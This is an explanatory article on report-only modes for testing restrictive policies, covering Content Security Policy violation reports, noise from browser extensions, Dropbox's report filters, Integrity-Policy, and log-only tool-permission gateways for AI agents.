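# Report-only modes: testing restrictive defaults on the web and in AI systems before enforcing them

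## What report-only mode is and what it is for

In report-only mode, software checks real activity against a restriction and records what the restriction would have blocked, but blocks nothing. This lets the people in charge of a system see what a new restriction would break before it takes effect. Website owners use the mode to prepare security policies for their pages, and companies that run AI agents use it to prepare limits on what those agents may do. Vendors also commonly call it log-only, audit, monitor, shadow or dry-run mode.

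### Dependencies nobody has listed

Report-only mode is useful mainly in systems that started out permissive. With enough users, somebody ends up relying on nearly everything such a system allows, such as loading a script from an outside server or issuing an unusually large refund. These users seldom tell the operator, so the operator has no full list of what people depend on. Enforcing a new restriction then causes breakage, meaning that legitimate behaviour the operator didn't know about stops working.

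In July 2009 the browser maker Mozilla was designing Content Security Policy (CSP), which lets a website send the browser a list of the scripts and other resources its pages may use. Brandon Sterne of Mozilla suggested that site owners could test a new policy by opening their pages in a browser that supported CSP and watching for violations. Gregor (2009), in *Clickjacking and CSRF*, a thread on a web-standards mailing list, replied that for Wikipedia this would work only if he visited every page that users might visit, with all their settings. Wikipedia ran on more than 700,000 lines of code and let users load their own scripts. Gregor expected a test browser to catch the most common violations, but to find the rest he would have to enforce the policy and possibly break everything.

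Nearly seventeen years later, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, turned it on. Until 5 March 2026, users' scripts could contact any outside domain. After a security incident involving such scripts, the foundation began to block many of those domains, earlier than it had planned. One tool that stopped working uses an AI model to check whether a cited source supports a claim in an article. A staff member called the old arrangement "a very high-risk state that people had nonetheless gotten used to living in" in the bug report about the tool, Wikimedia Phabricator's *CSP blocks access to publicai-proxy.alaexis.workers.dev; breaks citation verification userscript* (2026).

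The foundation's staff had spent a couple of months counting the reports that browsers sent in, and they allowed the busy domains from the first day. The scripts that broke were those with too little traffic to register, according to a comment in Wikimedia Phabricator's *CSP adjustments related to the 2026 user javascript incident* (2026). The foundation learned about these from complaints. This gap in coverage was a smaller version of the one Gregor had seen in manual testing.

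### Policies and verdicts

A policy is a set of rules that software can apply to each event as it happens, such as a script about to load. It also needs a default, which determines what happens when no rule covers an event. A permissive default allows the event, while a restrictive default forbids any behaviour that isn't on an allowlist, the list of what someone has explicitly allowed.

When a policy is enforced, the software blocks events that violate it. In report-only mode, the software checks events in the same way, but it records each violation in a violation report and lets the event proceed. The stricter policy being tested is the candidate policy, and the time it spends in report-only mode is the observation window.

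### Scripts on a web page

Web pages carry scripts, small programs that run in the visitor's browser. Every script on a page can access all of that site's data in the browser, regardless of who put the script there (West, 2011, *Content Security Policy*). Cross-site scripting (XSS) attacks exploit this.

Stamm, Sterne and Markham (2010), in *Reining in the Web with Content Security Policy*, give the example of a message board. An attacker posts a message containing code that loads a script from the attacker's server. When other visitors view the message, their browsers run the script as if it belonged to the board. The script can then steal, for example, the data that keeps a visitor logged in. A site can prevent this by cleaning everything its users submit so that browsers never treat it as code. Stamm and colleagues thought this cleaning was necessary but never perfect, and wanted the browser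 to provide a second barrier.

CSP is that barrier. The site sends an allowlist with the page, and the browser blocks anything from a source that isn't on it. The 2010 design also disabled inline scripts, which are written directly into the page, because a browser cannot distinguish those written by the site's developers from those injected by an attacker. This rule provides much of the protection, but it also causes a lot of the breakage because ordinary sites contain many inline scripts.

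### Tool calls by an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. To send an email or move money, for example, the model produces a request, called a tool call, that names a function and supplies the details. A program outside the model then runs the function. A tool permission is a rule about which tools an agent may call and with what details.

*Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial from Amazon Web Services, uses a refund tool whose only input is the amount in dollars. A gateway between the agent and the tool checks every call and denies any that no policy permits. The tutorial's policy permits refunds under $1,000, so the gateway allows a call for $500 and denies one for $2,000.

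Both arrangements put the check outside the code it restricts. The browser applies CSP no matter what the page's scripts do, and the gateway applies the refund limit no matter how the developers built the agent.

### Two examples side by side

Suppose the owner of an online shop drafts a policy that allows scripts only from the shop's own server and its card processor. One checkout page also loads a script from another company, which a colleague added years ago so that customers could pay in instalments. Everyone has forgotten it.

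Suppose also that a retailer's support agent can issue refunds of any size, and the operator proposes to allow only those under $1,000. The operator does not know that a few business customers regularly return equipment worth $2,000.

| | Shop page with the forgotten script | Support agent with a $2,000 refund |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | The script loads and the customer pays. The owner learns nothing. | The customer gets the refund. The operator has no reason to look at it. |
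| Report-only mode | The script loads and the customer pays. The browser sends the owner a report with the script's address. | The customer gets the refund. The gateway logs that the limit would have denied it. |
| Enforcement | The browser blocks the script, and the customer cannot pay in instalments. | The gateway denies the call, and the customer waits until a person steps in. |

In the agent's case, the log entry records a decision flip, which is a request whose verdict would change if the operator enforced the candidate policy. Flips matter more than matches with the candidate policy, because an existing rule may already deny a matching request.

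Report-only mode offers no protection. If an attacker injects a script into the shop's page during the observation window, the browser runs it and sends a report that looks much like the one about the instalment script. Someone who knows the shop well has to read both reports to tell them apart.

### The staged procedure

Moving from a permissive system to a restrictive default takes six steps: write a candidate policy, observe it in report-only mode, sort the violations, repair the behaviour or amend the policy, enforce the policy, and keep monitoring. The steps form a loop because more observation is needed after every repair or amendment.

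Developers can correct the guesses in a candidate policy by observing its effects. Before report-only mode existed, Stamm and colleagues did this by hand on a private copy of Mozilla's add-ons site. They first scanned the code for anything CSP might block and found 386 places, including 125 inline scripts and 182 event handlers (snippets that run when a visitor clicks or types). Then they turned on the restrictions one at a time and browsed the site.

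The ban on inline scripts produced 121 violations, left some drop-down menus empty and disabled an image preview. The scan had flagged 61 places for turning strings of text into code, but the ban on this produced only one violation, which had no visible effect. Many of the flagged places were in parts of third-party libraries that the site never used. The researchers, who had not known how the site worked, rewrote most of the affected code in about four hours and then saw no violations, even under the full policy.

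The test was easy because the site loaded nothing from other servers and its only visitors were the researchers, who tried to view each distinct part of it once. Gregor had called this method inadequate for Wikipedia. The four hours are decent evidence of how long it takes to repair a moderately sized site, but much weaker evidence that browsing finds every dependency. That uncertainty is the reason to observe real users.

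Sorting means deciding whether a violation comes from legitimate use, from an attack, or from something unrelated to the site, such as antivirus software on a visitor's computer. Legitimate use leaves a choice between changing the behaviour, amending the policy and accepting the breakage, and the Wikimedia case has examples of all three. The maintainer of WikiShield, an anti-vandalism tool with 70 active users, began moving the tool's media files to a different host, as he reported in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Adopt process (or migrations) to ensure tools and scripts acessing "external" resources* (2026). For the citation checker, the foundation added the tool's domain to the allowlist and, a few days later, the addresses of Anthropic, OpenAI and PublicAI. It accepted some breakage by refusing to add bare IP addresses, which its staff thought change hands too easily.

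Partial enforcement applies a policy to a small share of users, sites or requests before applying it to all of them. If the policy causes trouble, operators can return it to report-only mode. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes this return as a normal part of a policy's lifecycle.

Monitoring continues because software and its users change. Wikimedia kept a stricter report-only policy running beside the enforced one. This confused at least one developer, who saw a warning about a domain that the enforced policy allowed and asked whether the domain would be banned. Staff answered that the report-only policy mainly measured traffic to different hosts, and that they had no plans to remove the domain.

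### Two errors

The procedure has to avoid both blocking legitimate behaviour and allowing so much that the policy protects nothing. Trying to prevent the first error tends to produce the second. The shop's owner could stop every complaint by allowing scripts from any address, but the attacker's script would then load too. In 2009, Gregor foresaw that owners would allow inline scripts and arbitrary outside sources to get their advertisements and visitor statistics working again, and would think they were protected.

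He was largely right. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) analysed policies from across the web and found that attackers could bypass 94.72% of the distinct ones. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues suspect that a lack of testing is a main cause, because developers who enforce a policy without trying it on their users end up choosing a working site over a safe one. This account of developers' motives is plausible, but it is conjecture.

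Violation reports are far better at showing that a policy is too strict than that it is too permissive, because a policy that allows everything generates no reports. Stamm and colleagues began their trial with such a policy as a control and saw no errors or broken pages. An absence of reports is therefore reassuring only if the policy being tested was strict to begin with.

A guardrail classifier is a model that scores text or actions for risk and triggers a block when the score is above a threshold. AWS warns that the classifier blocks legitimate requests if the threshold is too low and may let threats through if it is too high.

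In the same 2009 thread, Bil Corry worried that a site owner would switch to report-only mode, see the site suddenly work, and wrongly believe the policy was now protecting it. Gregor replied that people who neither understand nor test their security would find some way to become falsely confident, and that he saw no value in designing against it.

### Where the idea came from

Operating systems had a similar feature earlier. SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, has a permissive mode that logs the actions it would deny but lets them proceed. On the web, violation reports were originally meant to alert site owners to possible attacks. Stamm and colleagues described a design in which the browser blocked a violation and then notified the site. They expected reports from even a small minority of visitors to make CSP worth adopting.

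On 16 July 2009, a web developer who hoped to use CSP asked whether a browser could report a violation to the site without blocking it, so that site owners could check that they were blocking nothing legitimate. The request appeared in WHATWG's *Clickjacking and CSRF* (2009), the same thread as Gregor and Sterne's exchange. Sterne answered the next day that the design had no such feature, "though nothing is set in stone". Within a week, Corry suggested giving the feature its own header, a separate line in the instructions a server sends with a page.

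In April 2010, Sterne, Stamm and Markham published a paper proposing this as a way for site designers to gauge how much work CSP would take. By May, Mozilla's draft specification (2010) described the mode as a "what if" scenario in which a site measures how much breaks. The draft also included a second use, testing a future revision of a policy already in force. In November 2011, Sterne and Barth (2011) brought CSP to the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes web standards. The report-only header has worked across browsers since August 2016, according to MDN's reference page for web developers, *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header*.

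## How a browser checks a policy without enforcing it

When a page arrives, the browser labels each of its policies with a disposition, either "enforce" for an enforced policy or "report" for a report-only one. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), a working draft still open to revision, defines the rules for checking both kinds.

### Two policies on one page

Suppose the owner of the online shop already enforces a loose policy and wants to test the strict one beside it. The server sends the checkout page with three headers:

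```
Reporting-Endpoints: csp="https://shop.example/csp-reports"
Content-Security-Policy: script-src https: 'unsafe-inline';
    report-to csp
Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only: script-src 'self'
    https://cards.example 'report-sample'; report-to csp
```

The first header gives the name `csp` to an address that will receive reports. The second is the enforced policy, which allows any script that comes over an encrypted connection and any inline script. The third is the candidate policy, which allows scripts only from the shop's own server (`'self'`) and the card processor, and doesn't allow inline scripts. The keyword `'report-sample'` makes the browser include a short excerpt of any offending inline code in its report, but doesn't allow any scripts itself.

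The checkout page contains the forgotten instalment script and an inline script that shows the basket total. It also uses an old library that calls `eval`, a function that runs a string of text as code. A policy that restricts scripts forbids `eval` unless the policy contains the keyword `'unsafe-eval'`, so both of the shop's policies forbid it.

### The order of the checks

For anything the browser has to fetch, the order comes from the Fetch standard, which WHATWG maintains and which calls on W3C's rules at set points. On the checkout page, the browser goes through these steps:

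1. It reads the enforced policy, then the candidate policy, and puts both on one list for the page.
2. It reaches the instalment script. Before requesting the file, it checks the address against the report-only policies on the list. The candidate policy does not include `instalments.example`, so the browser prepares a report.
3. It rewrites the address from `http` to `https` if its upgrade rules call for that. This address already uses `https`.
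4. It checks the address against the enforced policy, which allows it, and requests the file. If the enforced policy had forbidden the address, the browser would have treated the request as a network error.
5. When the file arrives, it checks both policies again, in case a service worker (a script with which a site can intercept its own requests) has substituted a file from somewhere else. Then it runs the script.
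6. It reaches the inline script, which needs no request, and goes through the list in order. The enforced policy allows the script and the candidate policy does not. The browser prepares another report and runs the script.
7. The library calls `eval`. The browser prepares one report for each policy and raises an error in the library, because one of the two policies is enforced.

A policy consists of directives, which are rules such as `script-src` that each control one kind of behaviour. If the same directive appears twice in a policy, the browser ignores the second one when it reads the policy in step 1. An owner who appends a new `script-src` rule without deleting the old one is therefore still testing the old one.

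Steps 2 and 4 can give different answers for the same request. In a change to the Fetch standard, West (2015) separated the two checks so that reporting would come before any upgrade to `https`. If an old page still requests the card processor's script over `http` and the candidate policy lists only the `https` address, the browser prepares a report. It may then upgrade the request, which an enforced copy of the same policy would allow. The owner can use the report to find the outdated link, but would be wrong to count it as breakage.

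The check in step 5 can inflate the number of reports too. On a literal reading, W3C's algorithm reports the instalment script a second time when the file arrives, because report-only mode didn't block the request in step 4. An enforced policy would block the request and produce only one report. The number of reports is therefore an unreliable count of how often something happened.

### What a report contains

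For the instalment script, the browser would send a message like this one:

```
[{
  "type": "csp-violation",
  "age": 4200,
  "url": "https://shop.example/checkout?order=1187",
  "user_agent": "Mozilla/5.0 ...",
  "body": {
    "documentURL": "https://shop.example/checkout?order=1187",
    "referrer": "https://shop.example/basket",
    "blockedURL": "https://instalments.example/widget.js",
    "effectiveDirective": "script-src-elem",
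    "originalPolicy": "script-src 'self' https://cards.example
        'report-sample'; report-to csp",
    "disposition": "report",
    "statusCode": 200,
    "sample": ""
  }
}]
```

The field `blockedURL` holds the address of the resource that violated the policy. The name is misleading in report-only mode because the browser still loads the resource. For code without an address of its own, the field holds a word such as "inline" or "eval".

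The disposition is "report" here and would be "enforce" if the enforced policy had caused the report. Helme recalls in *CSP reports now indicate their disposition* that site owners had to mark the mode themselves before browsers filled in this field, and that many forgot to update the mark when they changed the policy.

`effectiveDirective` names the rule that applied. The candidate policy contains `script-src`, but the report shows `script-src-elem`, a narrower directive that covers scripts loaded by a page element. When a policy lacks the narrower directive, the browser falls back to `script-src`, and then to `default-src`, but it still reports the narrower name. An owner who searches the policy for that name may not find it.

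The `originalPolicy` field contains the whole policy, which helps the owner tell which version of the policy a report is about. The status code is for the page, not the script. If running code caused the violation, the report can also include the file, line and column.

The report on the inline script has "inline" as its blocked address. Its sample field contains the first 40 characters of the script, `var basket = loadBasket(); showTotal(bas`, which is often enough for a developer to find the code. The field would be empty if the policy did not include `'report-sample'`, and it is always empty for scripts in external files.

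### What the browser removes

Violation reports can reveal what a site's visitors were doing, so W3C limits what the reports contain. The browser removes any username, password or fragment (the part after a # sign) from an address. If an address doesn't begin with `http` or `https`, the browser reports only its scheme. For example, a script embedded in the page as a `data:` address appears as "data".

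The rest of the address stays, including the path and everything after a question mark. In the example, the order number reaches whoever collects the reports. This may be harmless for an ordinary shop, but some sites send private links that let anyone with the address open a document or reset a password. W3C's *Reporting API* (2025), the draft standard for delivering reports, warns that such addresses can leak through their paths and suggests that sites that use them may need to collect their own reports instead of paying another company to do it.

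When a server redirects a request, the browser also leaves the destination out of the report and gives only the address that the page originally asked for. Otherwise a malicious site could request another site's login page as an image, read the redirect address from the report, and learn something about the visitor's account. Leaving it out means that a report may name an address the site's policy allows, because the violation happened later in the redirect chain.

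These limits protect visitors, but they do not make a report's contents trustworthy. An attacker who injects an inline script chooses its first 40 characters, and a poorly written dashboard might run them as code. The W3C therefore advises developers to treat every report as attacker-controlled data.

### Comparing the two policies

A page can carry any number of policies, and the browser checks each one separately. A script has to pass every enforced policy to run. Adding a report-only policy does not change what the enforced policies allow.

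This lets an owner tighten a policy in stages. The http.dev reference page *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only* gives an example in which the enforced policy allows scripts from the site itself and from one content delivery network (CDN), a company that hosts files for other sites. The report-only policy removes the CDN, so the owner can see how many scripts still depend on it. One report-only header can carry several candidate policies, separated by commas, so an owner could compare a looser and a stricter version on the same visitors.

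Only some reports with the disposition "report" are decision flips. The instalment script and the inline script are flips, but the `eval` call already fails under the enforced policy. To find the flips, the owner has to exclude violations that also appear with the disposition "enforce". The enforced policy must send reports for this to work, so both policies in the example end with `report-to csp`.

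The browser checks only what it attempts, so it never tests the candidate policy against anything the blocked library would have loaded.

### How reports reach the site

Browsers can deliver violation reports in two ways. The older one uses a directive called `report-uri`, which contains the address of the collecting server. The browser sends a separate message for each violation, with hyphenated field names such as `blocked-uri`. W3C has deprecated this method because one request per violation "simply isn't scalable", and intends to remove it once browsers can do without it.

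The newer directive, `report-to`, contains a name instead of an address. The browser looks the name up in the `Reporting-Endpoints` header, puts its reports in a queue and sends them in batches. It can send other kinds of report the same way, such as notices that a page uses an outdated browser feature. Chrome waits up to a minute to group reports, according to Chrome for Developers' *Monitor your web application with the Reporting API*, and the site can't control the timing.

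If a policy has both directives, a browser that supports `report-to` ignores `report-uri`. Sites can therefore include both, and older browsers will use `report-uri`. The collecting server has to accept both report formats.

By design, the newer system doesn't guarantee that reports arrive. Under W3C's draft, a browser may discard a report for any reason, or hold it until the visitor is on a fast, cheap connection. If an attempt fails, the draft doesn't require the browser to retry. A server can turn off its own reports by responding with status code 410 ("Gone"), which makes the browser drop that address for the page. If the name after `report-to` doesn't match any name in `Reporting-Endpoints`, perhaps because of a typo, the browser silently discards every report meant for it.

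Visitors can opt out too, since W3C requires browsers to let them disable reporting. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025) announced that administrators of company computers can now set Firefox's preference for CSP reporting centrally. If a large customer turns reporting off, a site could stop receiving reports from that customer's whole staff. These losses are more worrying than random ones because they can hide a group of users who all depend on the same feature.

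Scripts in a page can also detect violations. The browser fires an event in the page for every violation, even when the policy has no reporting address. With the newer system, a script can also register a reporting observer, a function that the browser calls when it generates a report. The script can request earlier reports too, because the browser keeps the last 100 of each type. Observers suit developers who want to add context to a report before storing it. However, an observer runs only while the page is running, and MDN's *Reporting API* page describes it as less failsafe than delivery to a server.

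The major browsers adopted the newer Reporting API for CSP over nearly seven years. Chrome began sending these reports in April 2019 and Safari in March 2025, according to *CSP violation reports*, a page in Web Platform DX's catalogue of browser features. Firefox was the last major browser to adopt the system. Farre (2026), in *Intent to prototype & ship Reporting API*, announced that Mozilla would turn it on by default in Firefox 149, released on 24 March 2026. A site still needs `report-uri` to receive reports from older browsers.

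### Limits built into the mode

A site owner cannot test the `sandbox` directive in report-only mode, because browsers ignore it there and W3C has defined no reports for it. When enforced, the directive restricts the whole page much as a site can restrict an embedded frame, for example by preventing scripts from running. An owner who wants to adopt it has to find out what it breaks in some other way, such as by testing it on a private copy of the site.

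A report-only policy also has to arrive in a header. Browsers accept an enforced policy from a `meta` element in the page itself, but not a report-only one. Owners whose web host doesn't let them set headers can therefore enforce a policy but can't test it on their visitors first.

If a report-only policy has neither `report-to` nor `report-uri`, the browser sends no reports to the server. A script in the page can still listen for the violation events, so MDN's warning that such a header has no effect is slightly too strong, but few owners would set up a policy that way on purpose. An owner who receives no reports therefore learns very little until they have deliberately triggered a violation and confirmed that its report arrives.

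### Report-only modes for other browser policies

Other browser policies besides CSP have a report-only mode. They restrict different things, and their reports differ enough from CSP's that a collector built for CSP may process them incorrectly.

| Policy | What it restricts | What a report-only violation records |
|---|---|---|
| Content Security Policy | Where scripts and other resources come from, and whether inline code runs | The address of the resource, or a word such as "inline" |
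| Trusted Types | Passing plain text to functions that could turn it into code | A CSP report with "trusted-types-sink" or "trusted-types-policy" in place of an address |
| Permissions Policy | Use of browser features such as the camera or the visitor's location | An attempt to use a feature that the policy would deny |
| Cross-origin opener policy | Contact between the page's window and windows showing other sites | Contact that the policy would cut off |
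| Cross-origin embedder policy | Loading files from other sites that have not agreed to it | The file's address and type |
| Integrity-Policy | Loading scripts without a fingerprint to check them against | The script's address |

Trusted Types rules are CSP directives, so they use CSP's report-only header. The other four have their own headers, each with a report-only version. They all use the names defined in `Reporting-Endpoints`, but the syntax differs. CentralCSP, a company that collects reports, lists the variations in its guide *How the Reporting API works*. The opener and embedder policies take a `report-to=` parameter, while Integrity-Policy takes a list called `endpoints`.

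When a page asks for a file from another site, the browser first checks whether it would refuse the file even without an embedder policy. If so, it refuses the file and sends no embedder-policy report. This removes some of the violations that a CSP user would have to set aside by hand. However, WHATWG's standard gives report-only violations of the embedder policy the disposition "reporting", while CSP uses "report", so a collector that searches for the CSP value would miss all of them.

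A browser that supports one report type may not support another. Safari gained the general delivery system in March 2023, according to Web Platform DX's *Reporting API* entry, but did not send CSP reports through it until two years later. The same caution applies to Firefox 149 and to the opener, embedder and Permissions Policy headers in every browser. Before assuming that no reports means no violations, a site owner should break each policy on purpose, in each browser that matters to the site, to check that reports arrive.

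### Subresource Integrity, a restriction without reports

Subresource Integrity (SRI) is a restriction with no report-only mode. A developer adds a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, to the element that loads a script. The browser computes the hash of the file it receives and refuses to run the script if the hashes differ. This protects a site when someone tampers with a script on another company's server. All the major browsers have supported SRI since 2018.

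Harmless updates to a script also change its hash. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) cites an earlier study that visited tens of thousands of domains daily and found that only 3% of scripts had unchanging content. For most scripts, a fixed hash would therefore eventually block a legitimate update. Subresource Integrity (SRI) doesn't warn the site before this happens or send a report afterwards.

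With SRI alone, owners also could not confirm that every script on a site had a hash. An early proposal for a CSP directive, `require-sri-for`, would have blocked any script without one. According to CentralCSP's *require-sri-for*, Chrome offered the directive only behind an experimental setting, and its developers abandoned it because too many pages would have broken once it took effect.

Integrity-Policy revived the idea with a report-only version. In *Intent to Implement and Ship*, Weiss (2025) presented the header to Chrome's developers as a way to require a hash on every script. In *Integrity Policy monitoring and enforcing the use of SRI*, Helme recommends starting with the report-only header to gather information before enforcing the policy. A site owner can then add the missing hashes one script at a time.

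If the site's owner adds the keyword `'report-sha256'` to a CSP policy, the browser reports the hash of each script it loads, even if the script doesn't violate the policy. After collecting these reports for a few weeks, the owner could see which scripts keep the same contents and can safely have a fixed hash. But the browser leaves the hash blank for a script from another site unless that site allows the page to read the file.

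It's less clear which browsers deliver integrity reports. Chromium's *Integrity-Policy-Report-Only*, a compatibility record from January 2026, lists support for the header in Chrome since version 138 and none in Safari. In *Intent to prototype and ship*, Kilic (2025) wrote that developers had already implemented Integrity-Policy for WebKit, Safari's engine, so Safari may have the enforcing header without the report-only one. Firefox 145 accepts the report-only header but ignores the reporting addresses and writes violations to the developer console, where only someone inspecting the page will see them. In its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026), Mozilla promised to add proper reports early in 2026.

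In May 2026, however, Web Platform DX's *Integrity violation reports* entry still listed no browser, not even Chrome, as supporting these reports. The entry may be incomplete for Chrome, since Chrome's own record is more specific about the header and Helme writes as someone already using it. But the entry is a reason to doubt that Firefox had added the promised reports by then.

Even with full support, Integrity-Policy would fill only part of the gap, because it reports only scripts that have no hash. When a script has a hash and the file doesn't match it, WHATWG's standard requires the browser to treat the file as a network error but doesn't have it send an integrity report. If a CDN updates a file and the browser starts refusing it, the site owner still has to find out from a broken page or a complaint.

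## Reading violation reports: false reports and missing behaviour

After a week in report-only mode, the owner of the online shop has a long list of violation reports and must decide what to add to the candidate policy. Some reports were caused by software on visitors' computers, such as adware, that changed the page, and the policy would allow that adware if the owner added everything on the list. The list also omits features of the shop that no visitor has used yet, so enforcing the policy will break something if the owner assumes the list is complete.

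### An experiment on four websites

The most detailed measurement of both problems is from early 2014, and browsers have changed a lot since. In *Why Is CSP Failing?*, Weissbacher, Lauinger and Robertson (2014) put report-only policies on four of their own websites: two personal pages, an institution's page and a popular analysis service. The policies allowed nothing, so browsers reported every resource that CSP covers. The researchers turned each report into the policy entry that would have allowed the resource and checked every entry by hand.

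Browsers at the time left the address blank in violation reports for both inline scripts and `eval`. To tell them apart, the researchers ran two extra policies alongside the main one, one to catch only inline scripts and the other to catch only `eval`. They then removed duplicates and some reports caused by a Firefox bug.

| | A (personal) | B (personal) | C (institution) | D (service) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
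| Reports kept | 1,100 | 21,800 | 48,000 | 7.1 million |
| Visitors' IP addresses | 78 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 14,400 |
| Policy entries generated | 14 | 221 | 226 | 1,113 |
| Entries left after removing extension addresses | 14 | 212 | 215 | 1,090 |
| Correct entries | 3 | 14 | 38 | 22 |

Site A contained no scripts, but the policy generated from its reports allowed inline scripts, `eval` and scripts from five outside servers. On site D, only 2% of the entries were correct, and many of those listed the same resource under different versions of the site's own address. Without such variants, the correct share fell to 0.8%.

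The number of incorrect entries rose with the number of visitors, from 11 on site A to 1,091 on site D. Each new visitor may bring new software that alters pages, while the site's own list of resources stays much the same. A popular site should therefore have a higher proportion of incorrect entries than a small one, although four sites are too few to estimate the difference.

### Why false reports are hard to recognise

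Many of the false entries came from browser extensions, small programs that people add to their browsers and that can alter web pages. Weissbacher and colleagues found extensions that blocked or inserted advertisements, price-comparison toolbars, an antivirus scanner and a note-taking tool. Internet providers changed pages too. One image on site A appeared to come from a visitor's mobile network.

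An extension is easy to spot when it loads one of its own files, because the address starts with a scheme such as `chrome-extension`. But removing these addresses eliminated only 43 of the 1,497 incorrect entries across the four sites. The other extensions had inserted resources from ordinary web addresses, including Google Analytics and large content delivery networks, which many sites also use on purpose.

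Browsers also differ in how well they identify extensions. A developer preparing a policy for one of Mozilla's sites described a confusing violation caused by LastPass, a password manager, in a comment on Mozilla's *[meta] Improve CSP console logging*. Chrome attributed the violation to an extension, while Firefox reported it as inline code at line 1 of the page itself.

Firefox later became better at identifying extensions as the source of violations. Larsen's *Filtering the Crap, Content Security Policy (CSP) Reports* compares two reports that most likely came from the same extension. A recent version of Firefox listed the extension as the source, while a version several months older listed the page. For WebKit, Safari's engine, the bug report *Some extensions triggers CSP violation reports* (2015) still had the status "new" after an edit in August 2022.

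A single extension can affect many sites. In *Add-ons, extensions and CSP violations*, Hunt describes reports about a font he had never put on his site, Have I Been Pwned. He traced them to Honey, a coupon finder with more than 9 million users, by installing it in Firefox and loading his page. Honey's developers told him they hadn't meant to load the font and had already removed it from the Chrome version.

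A violation report can name a familiar service even when the site's own code didn't cause the violation. According to Discourse's *Mitigate XSS Attacks with Content Security Policy*, none of the violations in a log from a site running its forum software came from the site's code. Some concerned Google Analytics, but Firefox's privacy mode or a privacy extension had triggered them.

Later evidence on the amount of noise is thinner than the 2014 count. *What we discovered when we deployed CSP* (Die Antwort, 2017) attributes all of the most frequently blocked domains in the developers' logs to extensions, adware or malware. The developers had drawn up careful allowlists and found no sign of attacks in those logs. Larsen, who runs a report-collecting service, estimates that simple blocklists remove about half of the odd reports. CentralCSP still calls extensions the largest source of noise that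 a site cannot fix. Larsen and CentralCSP both sell help with this problem and so have a reason to stress it, but Die Antwort's experience is consistent with their claims.

### Dropbox's filters

The file-storage company Dropbox built a filter for violation reports while preparing its own policy. Akhawe (2015), in *[CSP] On Reporting and Filtering*, explains that noise had made the ordinary reporting mechanism unusable at the company's scale. The filter checked three parts of each report and discarded any report that matched its rules before it reached the company's analysis system.

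Dropbox's filter first checked the scheme of the blocked address in each report. It dropped reports whose scheme belonged to extensions, local files or certain security programs. It also dropped reports of addresses starting with `http:`, because Dropbox never used unencrypted content.

Next, it compared the host with a list of 19 names or parts of names. The list included Superfish, a price-comparison service that injected scripts into pages, and `localhost`, which refers to the visitor's own computer. It also included an address belonging to Akamai, a content delivery network that Dropbox didn't use.

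The last check was on the violated directive. Dropbox's policy never contained `http:` or `:443`, so any report whose directive contained either one had to be about some other policy. Akhawe blamed extensions that modify the policy after the server sends it. Such tampering is common enough that Agarwal studied it in *Helping or Hindering?*.

These rules all depend on facts about Dropbox, so another site cannot safely copy them. At the online shop, for example, the rule against `http:` would hide an old page's outdated link to the card processor. The Akamai rule would also become harmful if Dropbox hired Akamai. Akhawe tells readers to check the list of hosts against their own sites before using it.

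It is safer to keep suspicious reports under a separate label, so that somebody can skim them from time to time. Larsen recommends a separate label for malformed reports and for those from browsers more than two years old, which he says make up about 15% of the total. He accepts that a real problem may occasionally slip through, because a team with too many reports may otherwise read none.

Akhawe argues that discarding reports is justified because the team only needs to know whether the policy will break the site, and browsers will block the filtered items anyway once Dropbox enforces the policy. This argument is good for adware but weaker for extensions that customers chose to install, because an enforced policy can stop those from working too. Customers whose password manager fails on the shop's login page may well blame the shop.

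Some false reports come from the browser. According to Report URI's *Dropbox wrote down how they deployed CSP*, Dropbox found that Firefox was reporting violations for code that had in fact run. It recommended turning off reports from Firefox until version 43 fixed the bug. This removes the false reports but also hides anything that breaks only in Firefox.

### Frequent reports and forged ones

Trusting common reports and ignoring rare ones may be unreliable, although it looks promising at first on site D. There, 98% of the entries were incorrect, but only about 4% of the reports led to them. The site's few real resources loaded constantly, while most of the injected ones appeared only a few times each.

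But the two groups overlapped. Browsers reported a script from Superfish more than 22,000 times, but the connection used by the site's own progress meter only 9,000 times. Any cutoff high enough to exclude Superfish would also have excluded the progress meter, and enforcement would then have broken it. Some of the site's alternative names appeared even less often.

Frequency is also easy to manipulate. The reporting address is in the header that every visitor's browser receives, and a report is an ordinary web request with no signature, so anyone can write one by hand and send it thousands of times. An attacker could send many reports naming a domain they control, hoping the shop's owner will mistake it for a popular resource and allow it.

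Akhawe considered putting a hash of the current policy in the reporting address and accepting only reports whose policy matched it. Dropbox had not needed to try this. The check would reject reports in which an extension had modified the policy, but a forger could load the page once and copy both the address and the policy into false reports.

Janc (2017), a Google engineer writing on a W3C mailing list, pointed out that an attacker who injects a script could craft it so that the violation report doesn't reveal the attack. He didn't consider this a serious flaw, because reports mainly exist to help developers prepare a policy and were never a reliable way to discover attacks.

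Filtering out reports caused by browser extensions makes it easier for attackers to hide. If a site discards reports whose code sample matches a known extension, an attacker can begin the malicious script with the same 40 characters. Larsen injected a script into his own page as a test, and the resulting report looked much like those from extensions, including the line number of 1.

Combinations of violations are more informative than totals. Weissbacher and colleagues noticed that a browser extension usually causes several violations at once, from the same address and browser. They suggested collecting these patterns and sharing them between sites. If no pattern explains a resource, the site's owner can search the site's code or try to reproduce the violation in a browser with no extensions.

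### Clean browsers and real visitors

Weissbacher and colleagues used the same four sites to test whether an owner could rely on reports from clean browsers and do without visitors' reports. Their crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, followed up to 500 links on each site and waited 2.5 seconds on each page. They also browsed the sites themselves and tried to use every feature.

| Valid entries found by | A | B | C | D |
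|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors' reports | 3 | 14 | 38 | 22 |
| Crawler | 3 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Manual browsing | 3 | 14 | 13 | 17 |

Visitors' reports revealed far more addresses than manual browsing on sites C and D, but most of the extra ones were alternative addresses for the same resources. Without these, the reports revealed three resources on site C that manual browsing had missed, and none on site D. People who know a modest site well can apparently find nearly everything on it by hand. This fits the trial on Mozilla's add-ons site, but it is weak evidence about a site like Wikipedia, where users load their own scripts.

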